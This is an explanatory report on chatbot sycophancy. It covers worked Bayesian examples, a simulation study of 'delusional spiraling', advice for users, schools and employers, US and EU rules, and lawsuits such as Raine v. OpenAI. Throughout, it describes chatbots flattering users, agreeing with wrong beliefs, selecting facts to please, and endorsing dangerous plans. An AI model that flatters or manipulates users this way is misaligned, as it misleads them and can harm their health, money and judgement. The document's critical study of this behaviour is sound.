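Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with 95% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong. Dana thinks there is an even chance that the café is profitable. Of 200 people in her position, 100 would be right and 100 wrong, and the model would agree with 95 of the first group and 60 of the second. Of the 155 people who hear "yes", 95 are right, or about 61%. The model's agreement should therefore raise Dana's confidence only from 50% to about 61%.

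If Dana believes that the model agrees with wrong users only 10% of the time, she will expect it to agree with 95 people who are right for every 10 who are wrong. When it agrees with her, she will be about 90% confident that she is right (95/105 ≈ 0.90). Her reasoning is fine, but she is mistaken about the model. If a model agrees with right and wrong users equally often, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

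Disagreement from a sycophantic model is much more informative than its agreement. In the example, the model objects to 5 of the people who are right and 40 of those who are wrong, so a person who hears an objection has an 11% chance (5 in 45) of being right. A user who has learned to ignore a chatbot's praise should still listen when it objects without being asked.

Telling Dana the true figure of 60% would lower her confidence from 90% to 61%, which might have been enough to stop her from signing. But she still wouldn't know whether the café made money. Knowing about sycophancy can correct a user's overconfidence, but she needs another source for the missing information. If Dana asked an accountant who gets such questions right 95% of the time, her confidence would rise from 61% to about 97% if the accountant agreed, or fall to about 8% if the accountant disagreed. Agreement from a second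 chatbot that made mistakes as often as the first, but independently, would raise it only to about 71%. If the second chatbot made exactly the same mistakes as the first, her confidence would stay at 61%.

In practice nobody will tell Dana these rates. She could test the model with plans she knows to be bad, as the Reddit user did, but she would need to try several. A model that agrees with wrong users 60% of the time will still object to a bad idea 40% of the time, so it may pass a test that uses only one.

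### When the user knows about the flattery

A long conversation makes this harder, because what the user says affects what the chatbot says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations with a perfectly rational user, who changes her mind exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She starts out undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. Each of the 100 rounds goes as follows:

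1. The user states an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently leans towards.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks at random, while a sycophantic reply picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion.
4. The user updates her belief.

Each piece of evidence points to the true answer only three times in five, so it changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 for a user who trusts the chatbot. Once she has seen 12 more pieces of evidence for one answer than for the other, she is over 99% sure of it. The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always flattered, because the user's first stated opinion determined which answer she came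 to believe.

The researchers then warned the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and explained how it chose its flattering replies, but not how often it gave them. She had to work that out from the replies. The warning made false certainty much rarer at every level of sycophancy. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she saw enough flattery to detect it and discounted what the chatbot said. She mostly stayed undecided, so she avoided a false belief but learned little about vaccines.

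Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts also helped, but it could still select which facts to report. A user who knew about the sycophancy was more likely to believe something false with this chatbot than with one that invented evidence. The researchers suspect that selective truths are harder to detect.

The simulated user has no friends, doctor or library to consult. Real people can look elsewhere, but they also reason less well than the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues point to Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a major mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, some people became more sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others didn't mind. One said that the chatbot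 was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Information campaigns and mandatory warnings are therefore worth having, but they can't be expected to solve the problem.

### Should users be expected to protect themselves?

There is a good case for expecting adult users to do something to protect themselves. They have a right to run their own lives, including deciding whose advice to take. They also know things that no company can. Only Dana knew whether she wanted encouragement or a critical review that evening, and whether she had described her brother fairly. Habits such as asking neutral questions and checking with somebody else work across products, including those of companies that have done nothing about sycophancy, and users can start now without waiting for a developer or a legislature to act.

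The effects are also large enough to matter. If leaving out their opinion removes much of the flattery, it seems fair to ask adults to leave it out before they risk their savings on a chatbot's answer. Someone who knows that this helps and still asks only for praise bears some responsibility for the result. Whether a company can use such carelessness as a defence in court is a separate question.

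But this argument assumes a calm adult with time, some knowledge of the subject and other people to ask. Many users aren't in that position. The Reddit users who caught ChatGPT out often did so because they already knew the right answer. Children are still learning what they would need to know, and may have little practice judging whether to trust an adult-sounding voice. Batista and Griffiths' participants were all adults, and the studies of wording used scripted messages, so none of this research shows whether children could use these techniques.

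People in crisis are at a further disadvantage. Huang and colleagues found that expressing distress and asking for reassurance, as people in crisis naturally do, often made models more sycophantic. The people who most need an independent judgement may therefore be the least likely to get one. It is unreasonable to expect someone having a panic attack to rewrite their message as a neutral question.

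A second opinion is also harder for some people to get. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), a conceptual paper by two employees of an AI company, argues that people turn to chatbots partly because they are lonely, can't afford human counselling or fear being judged. Talking to someone you trust is good advice, but it is of little use to people who use a chatbot because they have nobody they trust.

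So it is reasonable to expect more care from Dana than from a frightened 13-year-old, even if both use the same chatbot. But a company can't assume that all its users are like Dana. Some can't word their messages carefully, and a product that relies on careful wording isn't safe for them.

### What schools and employers can do

Schools and employers can take over some of the work that individuals find difficult. Schools can teach AI literacy, the knowledge and habits people need to use AI well. Warning pupils that chatbots flatter people is probably not enough, but they can see it for themselves in a single lesson. Half the class submits a weak essay as their own work and asks whether it is good. The other half submits the same essay as a stranger's and asks for its main faults. The class then compares the replies and checks them against the essay. The result may change with a different chatbot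 next year, which is also useful for pupils to know.

A school also chooses which products its pupils use. It can test them with mistakes pupils typically make, and it may be able to set standing instructions for all its accounts, so that a 12-year-old doesn't have to. Most importantly, a pupil who uses a chatbot for feedback should still have a teacher who reads the work and will notice if the pupil seems to be confiding in the chatbot about something serious.

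The Reddit study proposes building some of this teaching into the product. During the first weeks, a chatbot would ask new users how they would like it to respond, show them how to change the settings and explain what sycophancy is. This would reach adults who left school long ago. But it relies on the company to explain a fault in its own product, and people who enjoy the flattery may choose to keep it.

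Employers have more power than their staff because they choose the product and can test it before anyone depends on it. Parikh's test costs about a dollar per model, though it measures only agreement on trivial choices. A firm could write a better test from its own records by taking 20 old cases that it knows went wrong and asking the chatbot about each, with a hopeful comment attached. Dana's employer could have done this with a few sets of loss-making accounts before offering the app to anyone.

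Employers can also tell staff to ask a chatbot for an assessment before giving it their own opinion, and require a second person to check important decisions before seeing the chatbot's answer. Otherwise the second person may only repeat that answer. Managers have to leave time for this, however, and accept that the second person will sometimes reject a plan that the chatbot's answer supported.

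## What have legislators and regulators required?

Most of the law written about chatbots would have done little for Dana, an adult who wanted advice about money. American legislators have concentrated on children and on companion chatbots, which companies design or market for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. Among officials, state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have objected most directly to sycophancy towards adults, but they did so in a letter, which creates no new law.

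### A warning to 13 companies

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of several companion chatbots. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports that the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, West Virginia and New Jersey led the effort.

The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The model may do this by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate its answers, especially through flattery, agreement, validating doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. The last few items come almost word for word from OpenAI's account of its own mistake in an April 2025 update. The letter cites that account and uses its wording to describe a possible breach of the law.

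A second term, "delusional output", covers anything false or likely to mislead the user. The praise for Dana's accounts would meet both definitions. The letter links such outputs to news reports of suicides, a murder-suicide, a poisoning and hospital admissions for psychosis, and says the victims include people with no earlier vulnerability. It says that these reports "have implicated" chatbots, which does not show that sycophancy caused the harm.

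The boldest legal claim is that sycophantic outputs are dark patterns, which are designs that serve a company by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make. The usual example is a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. A California privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface that has the substantial effect of impairing people's autonomy or choice. The attorneys general extend the idea from buttons and menus to the words a chatbot writes. If courts accepted this, a state could act against flattery under its existing consumer protection law.

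No court ruling supports this claim in the letter. The attorneys general cite *DarkBench* (2025), a test researchers wrote for language models. They also describe sycophancy as something developers did not intend, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a design that serves the company. California's definition is based on a design's effect, so a lack of intent may not matter there, but a company would certainly raise it.

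The letter names four duties that companies may already be breaching: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. It then sets out 16 demands and asks the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Companies should:

- train the people who rate answers to recognise sycophancy, test models for it before launch and promise to publish the results
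- show a permanent warning about harmful outputs on the screen where people type
- name the executives responsible, judge staff partly on safety, and separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- let outside auditors and researchers examine their models, and let the researchers publish without asking permission
- log incidents publicly, tell users who received harmful outputs, and recall a product they cannot fix.

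The other demands mostly concern children, complaints and protection for employees who raise concerns.

The pre-launch test would have made the most difference to GPT-4o in April 2025, because OpenAI did not test that update for sycophancy. The incident rules would have added less, because the attorneys general suggest responding to high-risk outputs within 24 hours, and OpenAI changed its system prompt on the Sunday it recognised the problem. Naming an executive might not have stopped the launch, but the public would have known whose decision it was.

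Ignoring the letter would not itself break any law, and an attorney general would still have to sue under an existing law and prove the case. But the letter makes it harder for the 13 companies to plead ignorance, because each now has a written warning from 42 law enforcement officials. The law firm Fox Rothschild advises companies that use someone else's chatbot to take note of the letter too, since they may be liable for presenting its answers to customers. The maker of Dana's coaching app would be one of these companies.

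### The proposals behind the letter

Many of the demands had been made before. Five weeks earlier, three former officials of US consumer protection agencies had published 17 proposals through Georgetown Law, and the attorneys general repeated several of them nearly word for word. The former officials thought companies were unlikely to adopt the proposals voluntarily, because the proposals may conflict with how the companies make money.

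The attorneys general softened some of Georgetown Law's proposals. The original proposals called for government agencies to audit the models themselves if possible, whereas the letter accepts private auditors whose work regulators can review. The original proposals also called for companies to publish who authorised each release, and to stop paying executives in ways that reward using sycophantic designs to keep customers.

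The letter also leaves out the proposals on memory. The former officials wanted companies to publish research on whether long-term memory and long sessions increase sycophancy, and on whether they built memory features to raise revenue or to improve accuracy. This looks like the most serious omission, given how much stored notes worsened sycophancy in Bensal and colleagues' experiments.

The recalls and notices to users in both documents raise practical problems. OpenAI could withdraw its April update in about a day because the model ran on its own servers, but a company that lets people download a model can't take the copies back.

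Notifying users is harder still. A Georgetown Law paper recommends that notices include specific examples, modelled on one that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, made the period-tracking app Flo send to its users. Flo had to tell people that it had shared their data, but an AI company would first have to find out which users its chatbot had flattered, which would mean having a program read everyone's conversations.

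That program would make mistakes. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 conversations in which people ask for personal guidance are sycophantic, the rate Anthropic found on its own service. A grader that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would send 81 correct notices and about 46 mistaken ones, so more than a third of the notices would be wrong. A company could reasonably limit notices to serious cases, such as advice to stop taking medication, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed case.

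### Laws that mention praise

Washington's HB 2225 (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026) and California's Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) both restrict how companion chatbots may praise children. Other laws don't mention praise but may cover some sycophancy through rules on manipulation, self-harm or pretending to be human. These include California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots and the European Union's AI Act.

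| Rule | Who must comply | Duty closest to sycophancy | Who can enforce it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Take reasonable measures against manipulating minors, including through excessive praise | Attorney general and injured individuals | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Operators of companion chatbots that admit children | Take reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery of children, and assess risks before launch | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
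| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Anyone injured by a violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | Refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services, and remind users that they are talking to a machine | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Avoid manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | National authorities | February 2025 |

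In Washington, an operator that knows a user is under 18, or aims its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law lists eight of these, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", romantic role play, showing distress when the user tries to leave, and encouraging the user to keep secrets from parents.

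A parent who sued over praise would therefore have to show that it was excessive, that it served one of those purposes, and that the operator had not taken reasonable measures against it. The purpose would usually be the hardest to prove, because the company holds the evidence. An internal memo recommending one version of the chatbot because users came back to it daily would help the parent a great deal. OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* about a roughly similar comparison between versions, though not of a companion chatbot for children.

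California's SB 1119 requires an operator to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. This applies even if the operator never meant to increase engagement. The operator can still argue that the praise was proportionate, and the law gives no test for deciding that.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about methods. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill. At the signing, the governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, objected to giving children such technology and then placing "the burden on kids to defend themselves against it".

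An earlier version of the bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). It would have required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses, meaning those sycophantic enough to be likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. The law that Newsom signed contains neither definition.

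Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that her best friend refused to lend her money, and the chatbot replies that the friend was selfish and the girl should cut her off. This reply validates what the girl wants. Under the draft, a lawyer could have asked whether the reply's main purpose or effect was to keep her engaged and whether it was likely to impair her judgement. Under the final law, the lawyer would have to argue that the reply was praise or flattery, although it contains no compliment. A court might read "flattery" broadly enough to include telling someone she is right, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

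The distinction matters because compliments may be less harmful than endorsement, as Cheng and colleagues' results on warmth suggest. A company could satisfy the most obvious reading of the law by training its chatbot to stop calling children brilliant, without making it more likely to tell them when they are wrong.

New York may go further with a bill on chatbots that interact with minors, which lawmakers approved on 5 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). In Fox Rothschild's summary, the bill bars companion features that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with anyone under 18, apparently even if the flattery is not excessive. That wording would cover agreement as well as compliments, but it also invites objections about vagueness and free speech. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting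 Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide on the bills the legislature passed this year.

### Memory, time limits and other indirect rules

Some of SB 1119's other provisions may do more to limit sycophancy than the one on flattery. Operators must turn off, by default, the memory that carries a child's earlier conversations into new ones, and only a parent can turn it back on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, memory may stay on by default if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safety measures. Users of that age may also reopen old conversations, provided the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

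These rules fit Bensal and colleagues' results quite well, since the rules restrict stored notes more than old conversations. But the results came from tests with simulated users rather than children, and a child can still repeat a mistaken belief in each conversation.

SB 1119 also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. It requires measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking health or safety worries to a suitable adult. These provisions address flattery where it is most dangerous, when a child hears no other opinion.

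Most companion chatbot laws are less ambitious. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. All of them require the chatbot to remind users that it is a machine and to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to Pluribus News, New York introduced both requirements in 2025, before any other state.

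Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require the reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it at that interval only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

These reminders can stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were open to flattery even when they knew it came from an AI. A reminder that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would be more useful, though even that warning did not fully protect Chandra and colleagues' simulated user.

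The crisis protocols cover only some of the dangerous cases. They should apply when a chatbot agrees with a suicidal user that life is hopeless, but might not when a chatbot reassures a patient about cutting down her epilepsy medication, as Bowen Wan's parents allege one did, because the patient has not mentioned wanting to harm herself. According to the ABA Journal, Texas instead prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or violence, and New Hampshire treats it as child endangerment for a chatbot to encourage such acts, illegal drug use or sexually explicit conduct. These laws cover sycophancy when a chatbot endorses a dangerous plan, which is a small but serious part of the problem.

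California's two laws also appear to leave children with less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now. SB 243 requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content. SB 1119 deletes these duties. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) says that SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its replacement duties do not start until 1 July.

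### Operators rather than developers

The Washington and California laws place their duties on the operator, the company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT. If another company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, that company is the app's operator. Selling access to the model doesn't by itself make OpenAI an operator of the app. Legislators have therefore mainly regulated deployers.

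There is a good argument for this, because the operator can find out how old its users are, write the system prompt, switch off memory and set time limits. But it can't retrain the model, so if the model flatters children whatever the prompt says, the operator can only add filters or buy a different model. Large operators can probably demand better models, as a legislator might hope, but a small company with a few thousand customers has little influence over OpenAI or Google.

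In their letter, the attorneys general put the first duty on developers, who they say must prevent sycophantic outputs while training and testing their models and keep watching for them after release. Several state legislatures, however, have put legal duties on a group that only partly overlaps with the developers the attorneys general asked to fix the problem.

Which products count as companions is also unclear. California's definition covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose chatbot with memory could well meet this definition, and SB 1119 is named after a ChatGPT user. But MultiState finds that most state laws exempt systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship, so the same chatbot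 may count as a companion in one state but not in another.

Under California's SB 1119, Dana's coaching app might count as a companion if it remembered her and talked like a friend. Her employer would still not count as an operator if it provided the app only to staff for use at work. The app's maker would have to limit the app's flattery only towards children, unless it didn't determine its users' ages. It would then have to give everyone the protections meant for children, which is the only way SB 1119 might have helped Dana.

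### Manipulation under European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) protects adults as well as children and isn't limited to AI companions. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads a person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

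If Dana lived in Europe, her case could meet several of these conditions. She signed after the chatbot praised the accounts, and she lost $40,000. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if no one intended the distortion. But the word "purposefully" makes it harder to apply here. A prompt that tells a model to be upbeat isn't obviously a manipulative technique, and unintended flattery that emerges from training is even harder to fit. The ban would apply more easily to a company that told its chatbot to praise every investment because it earned a commission on each one.

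The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. That definition fits propaganda better than a chatbot that tells each user what they already believe, although a developer could use much the same tests for both.

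### What an outsider can check

Reminders and warnings are the easiest duties to check, because anyone can open the app, wait three hours and see whether they appear. Checking whether a company has published its protocol on self-harm is almost as easy. Washington also requires operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, and California will collect and publish the same figure from July 2027. The figure alone is weak evidence of how well an operator detects users in crisis, because one with 10,000 referrals may have a sensitive detector, a poor one that wrongly flags song lyrics, or more users than its rivals.

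Outsiders can also test for flattery. A researcher could open an account as a 14-year-old and submit a weak poem twice, once as the child's own work and once as a stranger's. Enough of these comparisons would show whether a chatbot flatters children. They wouldn't by themselves prove a violation, because Washington and California require only reasonable measures, and an outsider can't see what measures the operator took.

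Before an operator launches or substantially modifies a companion chatbot that it allows children to use, California requires it to assess the risks to them, describe how it evaluated each kind of harm, and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. If the operator runs only public tests, it must explain why it needed no others. An independent auditor then reports on whether the operator has complied, and the lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products. Further audits are due every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children.

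According to the National Law Review, operators must send the California attorney general a summary of the audit and publish a shorter one, but those with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from this requirement until 2032. Many companion apps may fall below that threshold. The attorney general can obtain a full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

Operators also have some room to decide when an assessment is due, because a substantial modification is one that "materially changes" what a chatbot does or how well it does it. A company that expected only a subtle change, as OpenAI did in April 2025, might conclude in good faith that it owed no assessment, then learn within days that the change was material.

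None of the American laws in the table requires a company to publish how often its chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. That figure would help users most, because it would show them how much to trust the chatbot's agreement. The Georgetown Law paper comes closest to recommending its publication. It criticises OpenAI for publishing occasional snapshots based on measures the company chose, with a warning that later figures may not be comparable. It calls for consistent measures over time, so that people can see whether harm is falling.

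### Enforcement so far

The Washington and California provisions on praise are not yet in force. Once California's takes effect, prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost an operator up to $50 million.

Children and their parents can also sue under SB 1119, including over flattery, but only for actual harm. According to the National Law Review, a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must be serious, so a teenager who became a little more stubborn after months of praise would have no claim. SB 243, already in force, lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000, but it imposes no duty concerning flattery. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law,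 and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that this allows private lawsuits. States can also sue under older laws like those the attorneys general cited.

### States against the federal government

The FTC could act without a new federal statute, because Section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers. Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues* (2026) suggests that Section 5 could apply when a chatbot misleads users or a company hides important facts about its limits or incentives. The FTC could plausibly target a company that sold a "money coach" without disclosing that it had told the coach to keep customers motivated. But an inquiry does not require companies to change their chatbots, and Jones Walker expected targeted enforcement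 rather than sweeping federal regulation. In June 2026 MultiState still described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled.

The federal government has done more to restrain state regulation of AI than to replace it. In December 2025, within days of the letter from the attorneys general, President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Supporters of a single national standard argue that a company can't reasonably build a different chatbot for each state. There is some evidence for this in the companion chatbot laws, under which an operator already has to keep track of three reminder schedules, several definitions of a companion and at least two standards for excessive praise.

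An executive order can't override a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and states have continued to legislate. Washington passed HB 2225 three months after the order, by votes of 74 to 21 and 43 to 5 in its two chambers. California followed in September, with the support of the best-known company it was regulating.

The order also calls for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare state protections for children. If Congress passed such a law, Washington's and California's limits on praising minors would probably survive. The few state rules that protect adults from sycophancy would be easier to override.

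## Who pays when someone is harmed?

The new state laws on companion chatbots mostly govern future conversations. People who say a chatbot has already harmed them, or contributed to a relative's death, have to rely on older laws on defective products, negligence and misleading business practices. Many of their lawsuits are against OpenAI and concern GPT-4o.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. California named Adam's Law after him. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his mental health. His parents allege that when he asked about suicide methods, ChatGPT only sometimes directed him to seek help. Fortune also reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems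 flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.

### The coordinated cases in California

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate their suits with the Raines', so that one judge could handle the shared pretrial work. Five of the eight suits concern deaths, including those of two minors. The lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make people dependent on it. They blame features including persistent memory, human-like empathy, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

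Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed, on 3 February 2026. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), he also added four newer suits, making twelve under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). He paused all twelve until the courts appointed a judge to run the proceeding, so OpenAI could not challenge the complaints in the meantime. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

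OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) said the company expected that appointment within days and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. The company asked the public to reserve judgment, because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

The claims remain separate under coordination, and each plaintiff still has to prove their own. The lawyers who requested coordination expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

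### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a claim of strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but does have to show four things:

1. The thing that did the harm is a product.
2. It was defective, either in its design or because it lacked a proper warning.
3. The defect was a substantial cause of the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind the law compensates.

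In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed people reasonable care and failed to take it. The plaintiff also has to prove causation and damage, as under strict liability. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and inadequate warnings under both strict liability and negligence.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability traditionally covers goods and not services. Someone burned by a faulty hairdryer can sue its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but generally has to prove it if they were burned by a hairdresser. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its California filings as a "software based service", and predicts that this description will decide the litigation if a court accepts it. That prediction seems too strong, because the negligence claims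 don't depend on the description.

OpenAI makes the same argument in federal court in Florida, where victims' families and survivors are suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reported on 21 October that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had again asked for dismissal after the plaintiffs amended their claims.

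Some older law favours OpenAI. The law student Benjamin Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually viewed software as a service. But the ruling he cites is a 1984 California tax case about programs on punch cards, and it's hard to see why it should settle who pays for injuries from a chatbot.

The most important ruling on the other side is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her ruling that the app was a product where the claims arose from its defects rather than from "ideas or expressions within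 the app". The company also argued that its chatbots' output was speech its users had a right to receive. Conway allowed it to assert its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech.

Lawyers disagree about how much this decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. Conway's words seem more definite, but she was ruling on whether the allegations were enough for the case to continue, not on whether they were true. Her decision doesn't bind California courts. The parties settled in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court tested it.

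Her distinction between defects and expressions is hard to apply to sycophancy. A single flattering reply is an expression, but a tendency to change the answer to suit the user looks more like a defect. A plaintiff could demonstrate that tendency by asking the same question with and without stating an opinion, as Li and colleagues did. If Dana's chatbot calls the café's accounts strong only when she does, the fault is in how it responds to her opinion. OpenAI could reply that a tendency is just many expressions, and that fixing it means changing what ChatGPT tells people.

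The plaintiffs have the stronger argument when the user's question has a right answer, because a court can then measure sycophancy without judging anyone's opinions. Social sycophancy is harder to measure, because a court would first have to decide how often the chatbot should have disagreed.

Recent cases about social media will encourage the plaintiffs. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube. The companies relied on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. On 9 June the judge let the verdict stand. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge, who found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, "regardless of any of the content". Meta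 expects to win on appeal. Endless scrolling is also easier to separate from the posts on a screen than a chatbot's flattery is from its words.

### When is agreeableness a defect?

California courts use two tests for a defective design, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that plaintiffs rely on both. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described a flattering chatbot as objective or honest, which suggests that ordinary users expect more independence than they get. But as more people learn that chatbots flatter them, they will expect less independence, and a company could pass the test more easily without improving its chatbot.

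The second test weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI's own figures could help plaintiffs show that a safer design was feasible, since GPT-5 scored about a third as high for sycophancy as GPT-4o. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 came out only in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died. California courts let plaintiffs use later improvements as evidence of a defect under strict liability, but not as proof of negligence, so the argument about products and services also affects which evidence plaintiffs can use.

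The safer designs that McGuireWoods lists from the complaints are more specific. Plaintiffs say that ChatGPT should have refused or ended conversations about self-harm, had better ways to get people help in a crisis, and used effective safeguards that others already had. None of these would make it less agreeable on any other subject. The Raines could therefore win without a court deciding that agreeableness is a defect, and a chatbot like Dana's could keep praising bad accounts.

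A plaintiff can also win on the lack of a warning alone. OpenAI could then comply by adding a warning while leaving the model as agreeable as before.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. One traditional method compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a test for sycophancy costs $100,000 and has a one in 20 chance of preventing $10 million in harm. The expected benefit is $500,000, so a company that skips the test is careless. OpenAI's failure to test its April 2025 update for sycophancy looks like an obvious example, but it can't help the Raines' case much. Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update began, so his parents need evidence about earlier versions of GPT-4o.

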